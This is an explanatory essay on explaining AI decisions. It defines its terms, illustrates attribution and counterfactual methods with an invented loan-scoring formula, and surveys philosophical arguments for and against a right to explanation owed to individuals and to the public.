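# Explaining AI decisions: what explanation is for, and whether ethics, safety or integrity should set the standard

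## What it means to explain an AI decision

An explanation of an AI decision is an account of why an automated system produced a particular output, in terms its audience can understand. Lenders use such systems to score loan applicants, hospitals to estimate patients' risk of disease, and some American courts to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. People now also act on assessments and advice from large language models, which generate text. A rejected loan applicant, a doctor deciding whether to follow a diagnosis and an engineer looking for a fault will often want to know why the system produced its output, but they do not all want the same kind of explanation.

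AI decisions used to be easier to explain because engineers built early "expert systems" from handwritten rules, and a system could explain its advice by printing the relevant rule. In *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) repeat an example from the expert-systems literature in which a system recommends a tax cut. Its explanation is that the preconditions of a tax cut are high inflation and trade deficits, and that current conditions include both. Most current systems use machine learning instead. A training procedure adjusts the model's parameters, a large set of numbers, until the model's outputs fit a body of data. Since nobody writes the rules for these systems, there may be none to print as an explanation.

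### The vocabulary

Transparency is the availability of information about a system, its data, its use or its workings. Interpretability is the degree to which people can understand how a model's inner workings produce its output. Explainability is the ability of a system, with the people and methods around it, to help an audience understand why it produced an output.

A model can be transparent without being interpretable, or interpretable without being transparent. If a bank published every parameter of a large model, the model would be more transparent, but probably nobody would understand it any better. A short scoring formula that the bank kept secret would be interpretable but not transparent. In *Seeing without knowing*, Ananny and Crawford (2016) object to the habit of treating the ability to see a system as the same thing as knowing how it works and being able to govern it.

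Official definitions of explainability and related terms differ. In their technical specification on the subject, the international standards bodies ISO and IEC (2025) define explainability as a property that "enables a given human audience to comprehend the reasons for the system's behaviour". They admit that the field's terms are inconsistent, and they use "explainability" as an umbrella term for the rest. In *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses "transparency" for what happened in a system, "explainability" for how the system made a decision, and "interpretability" for why it made that decision and what the output means to the user. Many other writers use "interpretability" for the mechanisms that NIST covers under "explainability". In an earlier draft, NIST (2021) called a system transparent if its output sufficed to evaluate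 compliance, and interpretable if people could use its output to make a meaningful decision. A rule that requires "interpretability" may therefore require quite different things, depending on whose definitions the reader uses.

The last term, justification, is the easiest to confuse with explanation. A justification gives reasons why a decision is right or permissible, and it need not include how anyone reached the decision. Suppose a model flags a chest scan as pneumonia because the image came from a machine in an intensive care ward, where many patients have pneumonia. A radiologist who then points to a shadow on the left lung in the scan has justified the diagnosis without explaining the model's output.

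ISO/IEC (2025) draw a similar distinction in a March draft of their specification. A rationale identifies causes that affected the system's choice, while a justification is information sufficient to choose the decision, with no assumption about what did affect it. Either counts as an explanation once it is expressed in a form humans can understand. Their "justification" is weaker than the ordinary sense of the word. For example, "The applicant scored below the threshold" is sufficient for choosing a refusal, but leaves open whether the threshold is fair.

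### Why systems are opaque, and what can become visible

Jenna Burrell's 2016 article *How the Machine "Thinks"* distinguished three sources of opacity. The first is secrecy. Companies and governments withhold how a system works to protect trade secrets or to stop people from gaming it. The second is lack of technical knowledge, since most people affected by a system cannot read code. The third is scale. A machine-learning model may combine thousands of inputs through millions of parameters in whatever way best fits the data, and the result need not resemble reasoning that a person could follow.

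The remedy for opacity depends on its source. A disclosure rule can remove secrecy, and training, or an expert acting for the person affected, can make up for missing knowledge, but neither does much about scale. Creel (2020), in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, describes a case in which scale was the only source. Detectors at the Large Hadron Collider register some 600 million particle collisions a second, and algorithms discard all but about 100 of them. When physicists considered using deep learning for this sorting, some of them called the change "a nightmare". Nobody was hiding anything from them and they had ample expertise, but they still could not have reconstructed why the new algorithms kept one event and not another.

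In *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, Greif observes that "opacity" sometimes refers to a property of the system and sometimes to the situation of the person trying to understand it. For example, the same code can be clear to its programmer but opaque to everyone else.

For systems that are opaque even to experts, Creel distinguishes three kinds of knowledge that one might try to gain.

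Functional transparency is knowledge of which algorithm a program carries out, meaning the high-level rules that take it from input to output. Climate models often lack it because their builders join many sub-models using fixes that have no theoretical basis and serve only to make the whole model run. After enough of these fixes, it becomes hard to say what algorithm the program follows.

Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code implements the algorithm. Cosmologists discovered gaps in their own knowledge when one survey team ran the same calculation in two standard software packages. Comparing the results exposed previously unknown coding errors.

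Run transparency is knowledge of the program as it ran on one occasion, on particular hardware with particular data. Creel's example is the scores that courts use to predict reoffending. These scores often use the number of prior arrests, so where the chance of arrest for the same crime differs by race, that difference affects sentencing. Someone could read all the code and miss the problem, because it lies in how the police gathered the data.

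One kind of transparency does not guarantee another. An engineer can know a neural network's learning algorithm exactly and trace every number through a given run, and still not know what procedure the network has learned.

### Ways of explaining, tried on one loan

Take an invented lender that scores applicants with this formula:

points = 3 × monthly income in thousands of euros + years at current address − 4 × missed payments

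The lender accepts anyone with at least 6 points. An applicant earns €2,000 a month, has lived at her address for three years and has missed one payment. She gets 6 + 3 − 4 = 5 points, so the lender refuses her.

The most direct way to explain a decision is to use a model simple enough to read, as this one is. It passes a test that Creel takes from the computer scientist Zachary Lipton, who calls a model simulatable if a person can work through every calculation from the inputs and parameters in reasonable time. Small decision trees and short lists of rules can also pass. For larger models, Creel cautions that following one case from input to output is weaker than understanding the whole, because a vast program may contain a very short path, such as one that immediately ends in an error message.

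The designer of a readable model has to restrict what it may learn so that people can follow it, which can be a drawback. The alternative is post-hoc explanation, in which a separate method, or the model itself, produces an account of an output after the fact. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) describes this arrangement as a model that approximates some real phenomenon and a second, simpler function that approximates the model. The model can then be as complicated as the problem requires, but the explanation adds a layer of interpretation.

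Feature attribution, a common kind of post-hoc explanation, assigns each input a share of the output, usually relative to a reference case. Suppose the lender compares the applicant with someone who earns €3,000, has lived at one address for four years and has missed no payments. That person gets 13 points.

| Input | Applicant | Reference | Share of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly income (€ thousands) | 2 | 3 | 3 × (2 − 3) = −3 |
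| Years at address | 3 | 4 | 1 × (3 − 4) = −1 |
| Missed payments | 1 | 0 | −4 × (1 − 0) = −4 |
| Points | 5 | 13 | −8 |

The shares add up to the 8-point gap, and the missed payment accounts for half of it. These shares are easy to calculate because the formula is a plain sum. In a model whose inputs interact, for example one in which a missed payment lowers the score more at a low income, each input's share depends on the order in which one replaces the reference values with the applicant's. SHAP, a popular attribution method, averages each input's share over all possible orders.

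LIME, another popular method, does not need the formula. It feeds the model many slightly altered versions of the case, records the outputs, and fits a simple linear model to the results. Creel gives the example of a diagnostic system that weighs hundreds or thousands of tiny factors. LIME can give the doctor reasons for a diagnosis of flu, although the system never contained those reasons in a form that a human could read. How closely such explanations match what produced the output, which researchers call faithfulness, is a separate question.

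A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to differ for the decision to come out otherwise. Wachter and colleagues proposed it as a way to explain automated decisions, using the example of a loan applicant who was refused with an income of £30,000 but would have been accepted with £45,000. Formally, the system returned score *p* because certain variables had certain values, and it would have returned *p′* if those variables had taken other values and everything else had stayed constant. Ideally, the explanation changes as little as possible, which Wachter and colleagues describe, using a term from philosophy, as finding the "closest possible world" in which the outcome differs. Most technical work tries to convey a model's internal logic, but a counterfactual describes only how the decision depends on outside facts, so a lender can provide one without explaining how the model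 works internally.

For the applicant above, one more year at her address adds 6 points and reverses the refusal. About €334 more a month or a clean payment record would also reverse it. Which change is smallest depends on how one weighs a year against a sum of money, which the formula does not specify. Wachter and colleagues leave the measure of distance open. They suggest that several different counterfactuals will often be more useful than the single closest one, and that the choice should take account of which facts a person can change. The applicant can wait a year, for example, but she cannot change the fact that she missed a payment.

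The attribution and the counterfactual are both correct, though they seem to disagree. In the attribution, the missed payment looks decisive and the address hardly matters; in the counterfactual, a different address is enough to change the result. They differ because the attribution divides up the 8 points between the applicant and the reference case, while the counterfactual gives a change that would cover the single point between the applicant and the threshold. The attribution also depends on the reference case. Against someone with an income of €3,000, ten years at one address and one missed payment, the shares become −3 for income, −7 for the address and 0 for the missed payment. Opacity causes none of this, since the whole model fits on one line. Even with perfect knowledge of a model, somebody has to choose which true account to give, and a lender that would prefer to talk about missed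 payments can choose a reference case that gives them a large share.

Neither account establishes whether years at an address ought to count. The lender might argue that people who stay put repay more reliably, and the applicant might reply that the rule punishes tenants and anyone who moves for work. Settling the dispute would require evidence about repayment and a view about fairness, and analysing the formula supplies neither. Wachter and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Their counterfactuals describe what a decision-maker's belief depends on, which need not match reality. In a footnote, they imagine someone who trusts a person more for being a Capricorn. A counterfactual would describe that dependence accurately. Neither method would reveal that the missed payment belonged to another customer with the same name, which is a matter of run transparency.

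Now suppose the lender replaces the formula with a neural network. A perceptron, the simplest network Creel describes, takes a weighted sum of its inputs and checks it against a threshold, much as the lender's formula does. A modern network stacks thousands of units or more in many layers, each feeding the next, and at that size a reader can't make sense of the weights. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of a network's internals, look for patterns of activity that correspond to something recognisable. They record which units respond when, for instance, an application shows a long stay at one address. Then they suppress or amplify that activity and watch the output. If acceptances turn into refusals, they have causal evidence that the network uses the pattern, not just a correlation.

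The lender might instead give the file to a large language model and ask for a recommendation. Many such models write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. It might mention the modest income, then the missed payment, and end by recommending refusal. A good part of its appeal is that it reads like a loan officer's notes. Unlike an explanation requested afterwards, it can influence the result, because the model uses the reasoning text as part of its input when generating the answer. But the text is also output from the network, not a record of its computation, and may not match how the model reached its recommendation.

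### Who wants the explanation

ISO/IEC list about a dozen parties with an interest in explanations, from data providers to regulators. Five audiences cover most of the disputes.

The decision subject is the person the decision is about, such as the loan applicant or a patient. Wachter and colleagues name three aims for explaining a decision to this person: to help them understand why it came out as it did, to give them grounds for contesting it, and to show them what to change to get a different result. Contestation means challenging a decision as mistaken or unfair and having someone review it. Recourse means the steps a person can take towards a different decision in future. An explanation can support one without supporting the other. Telling our applicant to wait a year gives her recourse, but if the missed payment was never hers, she needs to contest the record. In its guidance, the Alan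 Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, asks for reasons that the recipient can easily understand and an account of how the system's results apply to that person's circumstances. People also dispute whether the law gives anyone a right to such an explanation.

The user is the person, such as a loan officer or a doctor, who works with the output and has to decide how far to rely on it. Creel reports that doctors distrust diagnostic systems that give no reasons, and don't use them even where they have been shown to reduce error. Developers want to find and fix faults, and can use technical detail that would be useless to an applicant. An auditor examines a system on behalf of others and needs material to check, which a fluent summary from the developer may not provide. The public includes many people the system will never make a decision about. It is mostly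 interested in general policy, meaning what the lender or the state counts for and against people, and who chose those criteria.

An explanation that serves one audience well can fail another. The single sentence about waiting a year is nearly ideal for a loan applicant but almost useless to an auditor. The reverse would be true of a full record of the network's activity. Judging whether an explanation is good therefore requires some view of what it is for.

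A framing of AI explanation is a view about who is owed an explanation, what makes the explanation good and who checks it. Three framings compete in the debate over how to evaluate and regulate AI. In the ethics framing, institutions owe people explanations because of their rights, their autonomy or their standing as citizens. In the safety framing, explanation matters because it helps people find and prevent harmful behaviour. In the integrity framing, which is the newest, what matters is whether anyone can verify how a system got from its values and evidence to its conclusion, and whether that process is uncorrupted.

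## Reasons owed to the person decided about

The ethics framing is easiest to see from the position of someone who has lost something and wants to know why. In 2009, Washington, D.C. set out to improve a school system in which only eight percent of eighth graders performed at grade level in mathematics. The city introduced IMPACT, a model that rated teachers, and used the ratings to help decide whom to dismiss. The model was complex and proprietary, and teachers who lost their jobs could not find anyone to explain why. Sarah Bax, a mathematics teacher and colleague of theirs, asked how the city could justify evaluating people by a measure it could not explain.

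Vredenburgh (2021), in *The Right to Explanation*, compares the Washington teachers to Josef K., whom the authorities in Kafka's *The Trial* arrest and execute without telling him the charge. She thinks they have the same complaint, and that it supports a moral right to explanation, whether or not any statute recognises one. Several later writers, including some who reject her conclusion, have adopted her terms.

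### From an interest to a right

People don't have a right to everything that would be good for them to have. To test what counts as a right, Vredenburgh draws on the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who treats rights as constraints on what individuals and institutions may do at their own discretion. Because constraints are burdens, each one has to be justified. It has to protect a weighty and widespread interest against a standing threat, and do so better than the alternatives would. The burden also has to be tolerable, by which she means that nobody on either side of the decision could reasonably reject it.

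She means the interest in informed self-advocacy, a cluster of abilities that people use to look after themselves inside an institution. They can tell whoever makes the rules what they need and value (representation), adapt their behavior to meet the rules and get what they want (agency), and hold a decision-maker to account for a mistake or an unfair decision (accountability). These abilities depend on one another. For example, it makes little sense to spend years qualifying for a post if you could lose it through a clerical error that you had no means of correcting.

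Self-advocacy is important because people live under institutions that are both hierarchical and non-voluntary, whereas a right to life protects something people would want however they arranged their society. In a hierarchy, some people set the rules and have discretion in applying them, while knowledge of the rules and of the relevant facts is scattered across the organisation. An institution is non-voluntary if people cannot avoid its power, as with a criminal court, or if it distributes something they can hardly do without. If a decent life requires credit, for example, a person's dealings with lenders are not voluntary, even though she could in principle never borrow money.

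Vredenburgh uses two cases to argue that this interest is weighty. The first is punishment. On a widely held view, a state may punish people only if they had the opportunity to obey the law, and nobody can deliberately obey rules they have no way of knowing. The second is competition for scarce benefits. A contest is unfair if some entrants know what the judges reward and the rest have to guess.

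Opacity is a persistent threat to self-advocacy because the power and complexity that make self-advocacy important also make institutions hard to understand. The problem is older than computers, as Kafka's fiction illustrates, but algorithms have added new versions of it, such as platforms that automatically remove workers whose ratings fall below a certain level.

She argues from these premises that decision-makers have a duty to explain, because a mere freedom to ask would leave the answer to their discretion, which is the problem. They owe two kinds of explanation. A rule-based normative explanation states the relevant rule and the main reasons for having it or for applying it in this case. A rule-based causal explanation states the rule and general facts about what people can do to satisfy it.

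The lender in the previous section would therefore have to tell the applicant that it scores income, years at one address and missed payments, why it thinks each matters, and what generally helps people meet those criteria. It would not have to work out that one more year at her address would have reversed the refusal. Vredenburgh distinguishes the explanations she proposes, which concern the rules and the social world, from the counterfactual explanations of Wachter and colleagues, which concern the inputs and outputs of a particular model.

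### Four things to do with an explanation

People want explanations for contestation, for recourse, for planning their conduct and, on some views, simply because others owe them reasons.

To contest a decision, people need enough information to see what went wrong. The Australian government used an algorithm to detect people who had been overpaid welfare benefits, and it estimated their fortnightly income by averaging their income over the year. If a seasonal worker earned A$26,000 in six months and nothing in the other six, the algorithm would put her income at A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those in which she earned nothing and had a good claim to benefits. Once campaigners publicised the method, people could dispute their debts without learning how the system had produced their own notices.

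Vredenburgh uses the case to argue that a general account of the rules is often sufficient for accountability. It was sufficient there because the fault lay in the rule. When the rule is sound but the record is wrong, as when a lender attributes a missed payment to an applicant who has the same name as the customer who missed it, the applicant needs to know both the rule and which facts the lender used about her.

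Recourse depends on knowing what to change, so it matters whether the causal facts are about the model or the world. An applicant who learns that people with small debts usually repay their loans might pay off her credit card and find that she still has 5 points, because the lender's formula does not count debts. Stating the rule alongside the causal facts prevents this mistake. Vredenburgh still has a reason to want the causal facts included, since people who know only what a ranking or a score counts may pursue only that. For example, a university might add recreational facilities because a ranking counts them, without making its students any better off. The lender may therefore have some legitimate reason to keep vague the explanation that would be most useful to the applicant.

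A student choosing a degree may want to know what employers' screening software will select for in four years' time, and an explanation that comes with a rejection letter will arrive too late for her to plan around it. Vaassen (2022), in *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy*, points out that causal explanations can be hypothetical. A future applicant can ask which factors would play a part if she applied, and she can find the answer in published criteria without anyone having to explain an individual decision.

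The idea that people are entitled to reasons regardless of their use is harder to isolate, because in most examples the reasons have some use. *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* (Taylor, 2023) describes an insurer that refuses someone because of a pre-existing medical condition. She cannot change the condition, so the explanation offers no recourse with that insurer, but it lets her look for other insurance or vote for a different healthcare system. If reasons matter even when people cannot use them, the case for them must rest on something other than self-advocacy.

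### Autonomy, and whether the machine matters

Vaassen argues that an opaque algorithm can leave people with less control over the course of their lives even if it is reliable and free of objectionable bias, and even if they can have its results double-checked by a second decision procedure. They would then have little to contest, but if nobody can find out what affects the outcome, they still cannot prepare for decisions about jobs, university places or insurance premiums.

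He gets this result from a causal definition of opacity. A system is opaque to a person to the extent that she is not in a position to grasp the causal explanations of its outcomes. Roughly, something causally explains an outcome if changing it while holding the other causes fixed would change the outcome or its probability. For example, my weak references explain why I did not get the job if better references would have improved my chances. So a person does not know how to influence a system that is opaque to her. Improving the system's accuracy or removing its biases cannot give her that knowledge.

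Vaassen thinks the literature has neglected this point. He cites a survey of more than 100 texts on explainable AI that lists 28 aims, none of which is enabling affected people to influence outcomes in line with their own goals. He also holds that undermining people's autonomy undermines their responsibility. This seems right in ordinary cases, because it is hard to blame a candidate for failing to prepare for a test when nobody would tell her what was in it.

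On its own, though, the autonomy argument covers too much. People are ignorant of countless things that affect their lives, and in most cases nobody owes them that knowledge. An argument from deliberative agency tries to set a limit. Deliberative agency is the ability to reach judgements and to make and carry out plans on the basis of one's own reasons, and it requires knowledge. On this view, someone who lacks knowledge has a claim to it only if the lack affects goals that are important to her life and some person or institution is responsible for her access to that knowledge. Few people know much about Higgs particles, but nobody has wronged them. A driver who hasn't heard about a blocked roundabout suffers only a trivial loss. A patient deciding on surgery without knowing the chances of recovery meets both conditions.

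Defenders of this argument compare withholding reasons with lying. If someone borrows money with a false promise to repay it, the lender agrees to a loan but ends up giving the money away, so the lie has denied the lender a choice. Similarly, if a patient asks why she needs surgery and her doctor answers with technical detail she cannot understand, she is unable to choose. This is the best argument for giving reasons as a form of respect, and it is convincing in medicine, where doctors already have a duty to act in the patient's interest. It is less convincing for a bank. Lying is wrong because it creates a false belief, but silence is wrong only if there is a duty to speak, and whether the bank has that duty is the question at issue.

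The argument also leads to the symmetry thesis, according to which automated decisions raise no special moral claim just because a machine made them. Whether a decision is problematic depends on what was decided and why, whoever or whatever made it. Suppose an overworked doctor telephones a patient, tells her she needs heart surgery and hangs up. The patient has as good a claim to an explanation as she would if software had recommended the operation. Yet people happily let software choose their music and their route to work. On this view, no decision is purely automated either, since people choose the training data, set the thresholds and decide to use the system. Automated decisions can seem to call for explanation more urgently because people often understand them less well than they understand each other.

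Vredenburgh agrees that her argument applies to any institution that depends on self-advocacy for its fairness, with or without algorithms. The thesis also helps determine whom to ask for reasons. Taylor argues that to seek the reasons for a decision is to treat its source as a rational being, and that doing so with an automated system is as wrongheaded as blaming a tree for dropping a branch on one's car. The commentator Stephen Downes quotes this passage and replies that humans don't work that way either. A defender of symmetry can reply that the applicant should ask the bank rather than the neural network. The bank can tell her why it uses the system and what it hopes to predict. But it may still be unable to explain why a long stay at one address counted for so much in her case, and Taylor's difficulty remains for that question.

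Holding human and automated decisions to the same standard does not settle whether that standard should be high or low. Defenders of deliberative agency favor a high one, concluding that people owe each other explanations for serious decisions of every kind. Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, start from a similar observation but favor a lower one. They object that advocates of the right demand, without good reason, more justification for certain automated decisions than for comparable matters in social and natural science policy. Vredenburgh does not draw such a line between human and automated decisions, but the objection could still apply to her if, say, a public health measure can leave someone much worse off without anyone owing that person an individual explanation.

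### Whether explanation is the right remedy

Even an important interest supports a right to explanation only if explanations protect it better than other measures would. Vredenburgh tests this with the case of Kyle Behm, who applied in 2012 and 2013 for several low-skill service jobs he was qualified for. All of the applications involved personality tests, and every employer rejected him. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result. Behm had been diagnosed with bipolar disorder about eighteen months earlier. His father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint with the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission.

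Nobody explained the rejections to Behm, but a single piece of evidence was enough to start a complaint, and evidence is usually easier to provide than an explanation. Vredenburgh replies that most people in Behm's position do not have a father who is a lawyer. A layperson who learns that an employer rejected her because of her credit score may not realise that there is anything to object to. She would need to know that the employer treats the score as a sign of trustworthiness, and that the score is a doubtful measure of it.

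This is a good reply for people who have to manage alone. Vredenburgh weakens it when she later adds that institutions should provide free experts and advocates, because everyone would then have someone like Behm's father. A free advocate might manage with evidence, as he did. But the advocate could challenge a test more easily if the employer had to state what it was supposed to measure, so free experts would reduce the need for a normative explanation without removing it.

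Karlan and Kugelberg take the point about alternatives much further. They examine the most plausible versions of the right: an explanation of a specific bureaucratic decision, an explanation that public reason requires, and a higher-level explanation of a whole system of automated decision-making. ("Public reason" is the idea that those who exercise power must be able to justify it in terms citizens can accept.) They conclude that such a right is superfluous, impossible to satisfy, or not the best way to secure the goods its advocates want. They allow exceptions, for instance where only an explanation would catch an unjustified individual decision, but consider them "too rare and scattered" to support a right.

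The exception deserves more weight than Karlan and Kugelberg give it. A refusal based on another customer's missed payment looks like any other refusal until someone checks it. If only an explanation will reveal the error, an institution cannot reserve explanations for the people who need them, because it does not know who they are. Similarly, most people whom a court convicts fairly would lose an appeal, but that does not make the right to appeal pointless. The analogy is limited because it assumes that explaining routine refusals takes little effort. That is probably true of telling applicants which facts the lender used, but it may not be true of reconstructing how a neural network weighed them. Karlan and Kugelberg's argument is much stronger for that more ambitious kind of explanation.

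Another alternative is to ask for a justification instead of an explanation. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, distinguish motivating reasons, on which an agent acted, from normative reasons, which count in favour of an action. In their view, an effective explanation has to give motivating reasons, which algorithms cannot provide, while an effective justification needs only normative reasons. They conclude that people can trust a justifiable model that nobody can explain. Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026), in *All you need is…. justification*, argue that telling people why an algorithm's decision is correct helps them contest decisions and plan better than showing them how the algorithm works.

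Vredenburgh differs from these writers less than the vocabulary suggests. Her normative explanations consist largely of what they would call justification, and she too denies that accountability usually requires motivating reasons. But she ties the reasons to the rule that the institution applies, and people seem to need that tie to contest a decision. Suppose a lender's system refuses an applicant over a missed payment that was not hers, and the lender defends the refusal by pointing to her low income. Low income might be a reasonable ground for refusal, but citing it would distract the applicant from the mistake.

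Taylor recommends evaluating automated decisions by their outcomes, partly because she doubts that many systems can yield the explanations people want. In 2020, when the pandemic prevented examinations, automated calculations determined the grades of many British school students. The calculations factored in each school's expected performance, which lowered the grades of students at weaker schools. Comparing grades between schools could expose that pattern without explaining any individual student's grade, but a student could not learn from the comparison whether her own grade was wrong. Taylor treats fairness, autonomy and the prevention of social harm as separate motives for explanation. Outcomes are a better guide to social harm and to fairness across a population than to whether one person can pursue her plans.

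### The price of a good explanation

Vredenburgh presents the problem of cost as a dilemma. A useful explanation has to be true, and its recipient has to be able to understand it. A lender that simplifies its account may leave out what matters, but if it includes everything, only experts and people who can pay them will benefit. The lender could tailor each explanation to its recipient, but it would need extensive data about individuals, detailed records of every decision and staff to deliver the explanations.

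Her solution is for institutions to give less detail and more help. They should describe their rules at a high level, which Creel calls functional transparency. For a neural network, they can use a simpler model with explicit rules as a post-hoc explanation, after testing whether its outputs match the network's on new cases. The free experts would help recipients understand what they cannot work out themselves. When Indiana piloted automated welfare eligibility, state senator Vi Simpson complained that people no longer understood a denial for "failure to cooperate". Previously, they could have called a caseworker to learn which document or signature was missing.

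A simple model that usually matches a complicated one will still misdescribe some decisions, and these may well concern people in unusual circumstances, like the Australian seasonal workers. Vredenburgh concedes that some systems may allow only abstract and somewhat inaccurate explanations, and discusses the worry that these could create an illusion of understanding and leave more room for unfairness. Her response depends on the stakes, and she holds that there is no right to explanation where little is at stake. An institution that imposes serious harms or distributes entitlements may not use an opaque procedure that gives people no opportunity to understand how to comply. More abstract explanations are acceptable where an institution distributes important benefits, because fair competition requires only that competitors be equally well placed to understand the criteria, and an AI system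 could provide much of the explanation.

This gives sensible results in clear cases, such as criminal punishment and film recommendations, but hiring is more difficult. Vredenburgh treats a single employer's decision about an application as lower in stakes than a credit decision, but Behm faced the same kind of test everywhere he applied. The rejections together had very high stakes for him, even though each one alone had low stakes. Vredenburgh says that people need less personalised explanations when banks use different scoring models. By the same reasoning, they need more personalised ones when many employers screen people in the same way.

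Cordasco and Véliz, writing in the *Journal of Business Ethics* in 2026, grant that people have an interest in self-advocacy. To serve that interest, explanations would have to be reliable, meaning that they track the truth, and verifiable, meaning that someone else can check them. Cordasco and Véliz argue that both requirements conflict with accuracy in what they call open-ended decision environments, where the decision-maker has to discover the criteria and cannot set them in advance. They find this conflict in human decisions and a structurally similar one in AI systems.

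The conflict could arise, for example, when an employer is hiring someone to lead a new kind of research and learns what makes a good leader partly by meeting the candidates. If the employer promises reasons that an outsider can check, it will tend to favour publications and years of experience, and may miss the best person. If it relies on everything it notices, it may choose better, but its stated reasons will be hard to verify and may not be the ones it acted on. Cordasco and Véliz conclude that requiring "thick" explanations in general would systematically make decisions worse, so the interest in self-advocacy cannot by itself ground a general right. Where institutions do owe thick explanations, they owe them for the sake of legality, fairness or trust.

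The loss of accuracy also harms the people being decided about. A less accurate lender will refuse more people who would have repaid, and they could reasonably object to a rule that caused this. So the argument counts against the right even on Vredenburgh's own test of tolerable cost. How widely the argument applies depends on how many decisions are open-ended. Decisions about eligibility for a welfare benefit usually are not, because lawmakers have set the criteria and an official can cite them without any loss of accuracy. Credit decisions are in between, since the lender knows that it wants repayment but discovers from data what predicts it.

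Vredenburgh can also reply that she does not require detailed explanations. High-level rules can be given without replacing the complicated model, which avoids much of the conflict. But a less detailed explanation is harder for people to check against their own case, and on Cordasco and Véliz's account, an explanation that nobody can check does little for self-advocacy.

*Accuracy is not all you need!* (2026) instead proposes changing what the AI system does. It recommends avoiding applications that largely replace human decision-making and leave people to check the outputs. In other roles, even an opaque system can support high-risk decisions, because what ultimately matters is being able to explain the decision. A caseworker who uses a model to find files that need attention, and then applies the eligibility rules herself, can explain her decision without explaining the model. But her explanation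 will not cover the model's influence on whose file she opens.

### Who has to do the work

Edwards and Veale (2018), in *Enslaving the Algorithm*, object that a right to explanation leaves individuals to do most of the work of requesting an explanation, understanding it and acting on it. European data protection law already lets people ask organisations for the personal data held about them, but these requests take a great deal of time and persistence, and in practice mainly journalists and insiders use them effectively. Edwards and Veale expect even fewer people to use a right to explanation, particularly where legal aid is scarce and people have little means of suing as a group.

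Even people who get an explanation may find that it does not help. Designers rarely write bias into a system on purpose, and even researchers with the whole dataset can find it difficult to detect. The bias may be visible only in a comparison across all users, which no individual can make from her own explanation. The remedy also often comes too late. In the United States, automated predictions of reoffending discriminated against Black defendants for years before the discrimination became apparent.

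Edwards and Veale also warn of a "transparency fallacy", in which a right gives the impression that something has been done while nothing improves. They compare it with consent to privacy policies. Consent was once a real protection, but people now click through policies they do not read and could not negotiate, and the click mostly validates what the company was going to do anyway. They would rather see more effort go into better decisions, through impact assessments, data protection built into the design of systems, and agencies that act on users' behalf. They still firmly support keeping individual rights as one of the available remedies.

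Vredenburgh's free experts answer part of this. An expert who hears from many people can notice patterns that none of them could see alone. Vredenburgh also thinks that evidence of a pattern can trigger the demand for reasons. For instance, under a rule of thumb in US employment law, a protected group's hiring rate is a warning sign if it is 80 percent or less of the rate for the most successful group. If an employer hires 50 of 100 men who apply and 30 of 100 women, the women's rate is 60 percent of the men's, and the employer has to justify its procedure even if no applicant has worked out why she was turned down.

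By this point, however, the experts and the statistics protect people more than the explanations do. The arrangement also gives individuals a new party to rely on. Pamuk argues in *Beyond Transparency* that counterfactual explanations and transparency both promise to empower individuals but create problematic relationships of dependence between the public, officials and AI experts. A free advocate is better than none, but an applicant who cannot judge the explanation may be no better able to judge the advocate's reading of it.

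Better design cannot fully replace explanation. An impact assessment done before a lender launches its system will not catch a clerk recording a missed payment against the wrong customer two years later. The applicant is the person most likely to notice that mistake, but only if the lender shows her the record. Prevention and collective scrutiny are better suited to biased rules, which she could not have detected anyway.

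The objections are therefore strongest against a general right to a detailed explanation of every important decision, and they leave a narrower claim largely intact. When an institution applies settled criteria to impose a serious harm or withhold an entitlement, it should tell the person affected what the rule is, the main reason for it and which facts about them it used. In competitive or open-ended decisions such as hiring, the person has a weaker claim, mostly to published criteria and to reasons when there is evidence of unfairness. In both cases, they need somewhere to take a complaint. Vredenburgh notes that people cannot use an explanation of why the state denied them benefits to overturn the denial unless there is an appeals process, and that an appeals process is of little use to people who cannot tell whether they should appeal.

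## Reasons owed to the public

Even if a welfare agency gave every refused applicant a satisfactory explanation, someone who had never applied could still object to how the agency used its power, for instance if she learned that a software contractor had quietly written the eligibility rules. Her complaint belongs to the political strand of the ethics framing, in which institutions owe the public reasons whether or not anyone asks for them. Strandburg (2019), in *Rulemaking and Inscrutable Automated Decision Tools*, observes that the debate about opaque systems has focused mainly on explanations to decision subjects.

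The political idea predates AI. In *Reason-Giving and Accountability*, Staszewski (2009) drew on deliberative theories of democracy to argue that the legitimacy of a policy choice depends on the reasons officials can give for it, and that giving reasons is a way of holding officials to account.

### From power to publicity

The most developed version of this argument as applied to AI is in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations* (Lazar, 2022). It begins with power, defined as the ability to shape other people's prospects, options and attitudes when they can't do the same to you. AI lets fewer people exercise more power over more of everyone else's lives. Lazar's example is COMPAS, a score that American courts use when deciding whom to detain before trial. In the past, nobody could influence bail decisions across many jurisdictions without going through legislatures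 or courts. The head of the company that owns COMPAS could now do so by telling its engineers to adopt a different definition of fairness.

Lazar argues that the use of power needs more than good ends to be permissible. Those who hold power must also follow rules that limit what they may do, treat like cases alike and let people challenge the result, which he calls procedural legitimacy. They must also have the right to exercise that power, which he calls proper authority. He traces this right to authorisation by the people subject to the power, typically through democratic processes, so a wise and kindly dictator would still lack it. Lazar allows that an extremely important goal can sometimes override both requirements.

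Lazar then argues that legitimacy and authority require publicity, meaning that reasonably competent members of the political community must be able to determine that the powerful have met both standards. One reason is practical, since people cannot hold an official to account for a breach they cannot detect. But he also makes the stronger claim that publicity is part of what legitimacy and authority are. In one example, a town uses a computer to pick 1,000 litter constables at random, notifies only the people chosen and keeps no record. The next day, one of them orders you to pick up litter that you did not drop. The town did select the constable, but he cannot show it, and Lazar concludes that the attempt to give him authority has failed.

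An opaque system can put a whole agency in the constable's position. The agency may be following a proper rule under a proper mandate, but if the software is secret, or too complicated for anyone to tell what rule it applies, the public has to take the agency's word for that.

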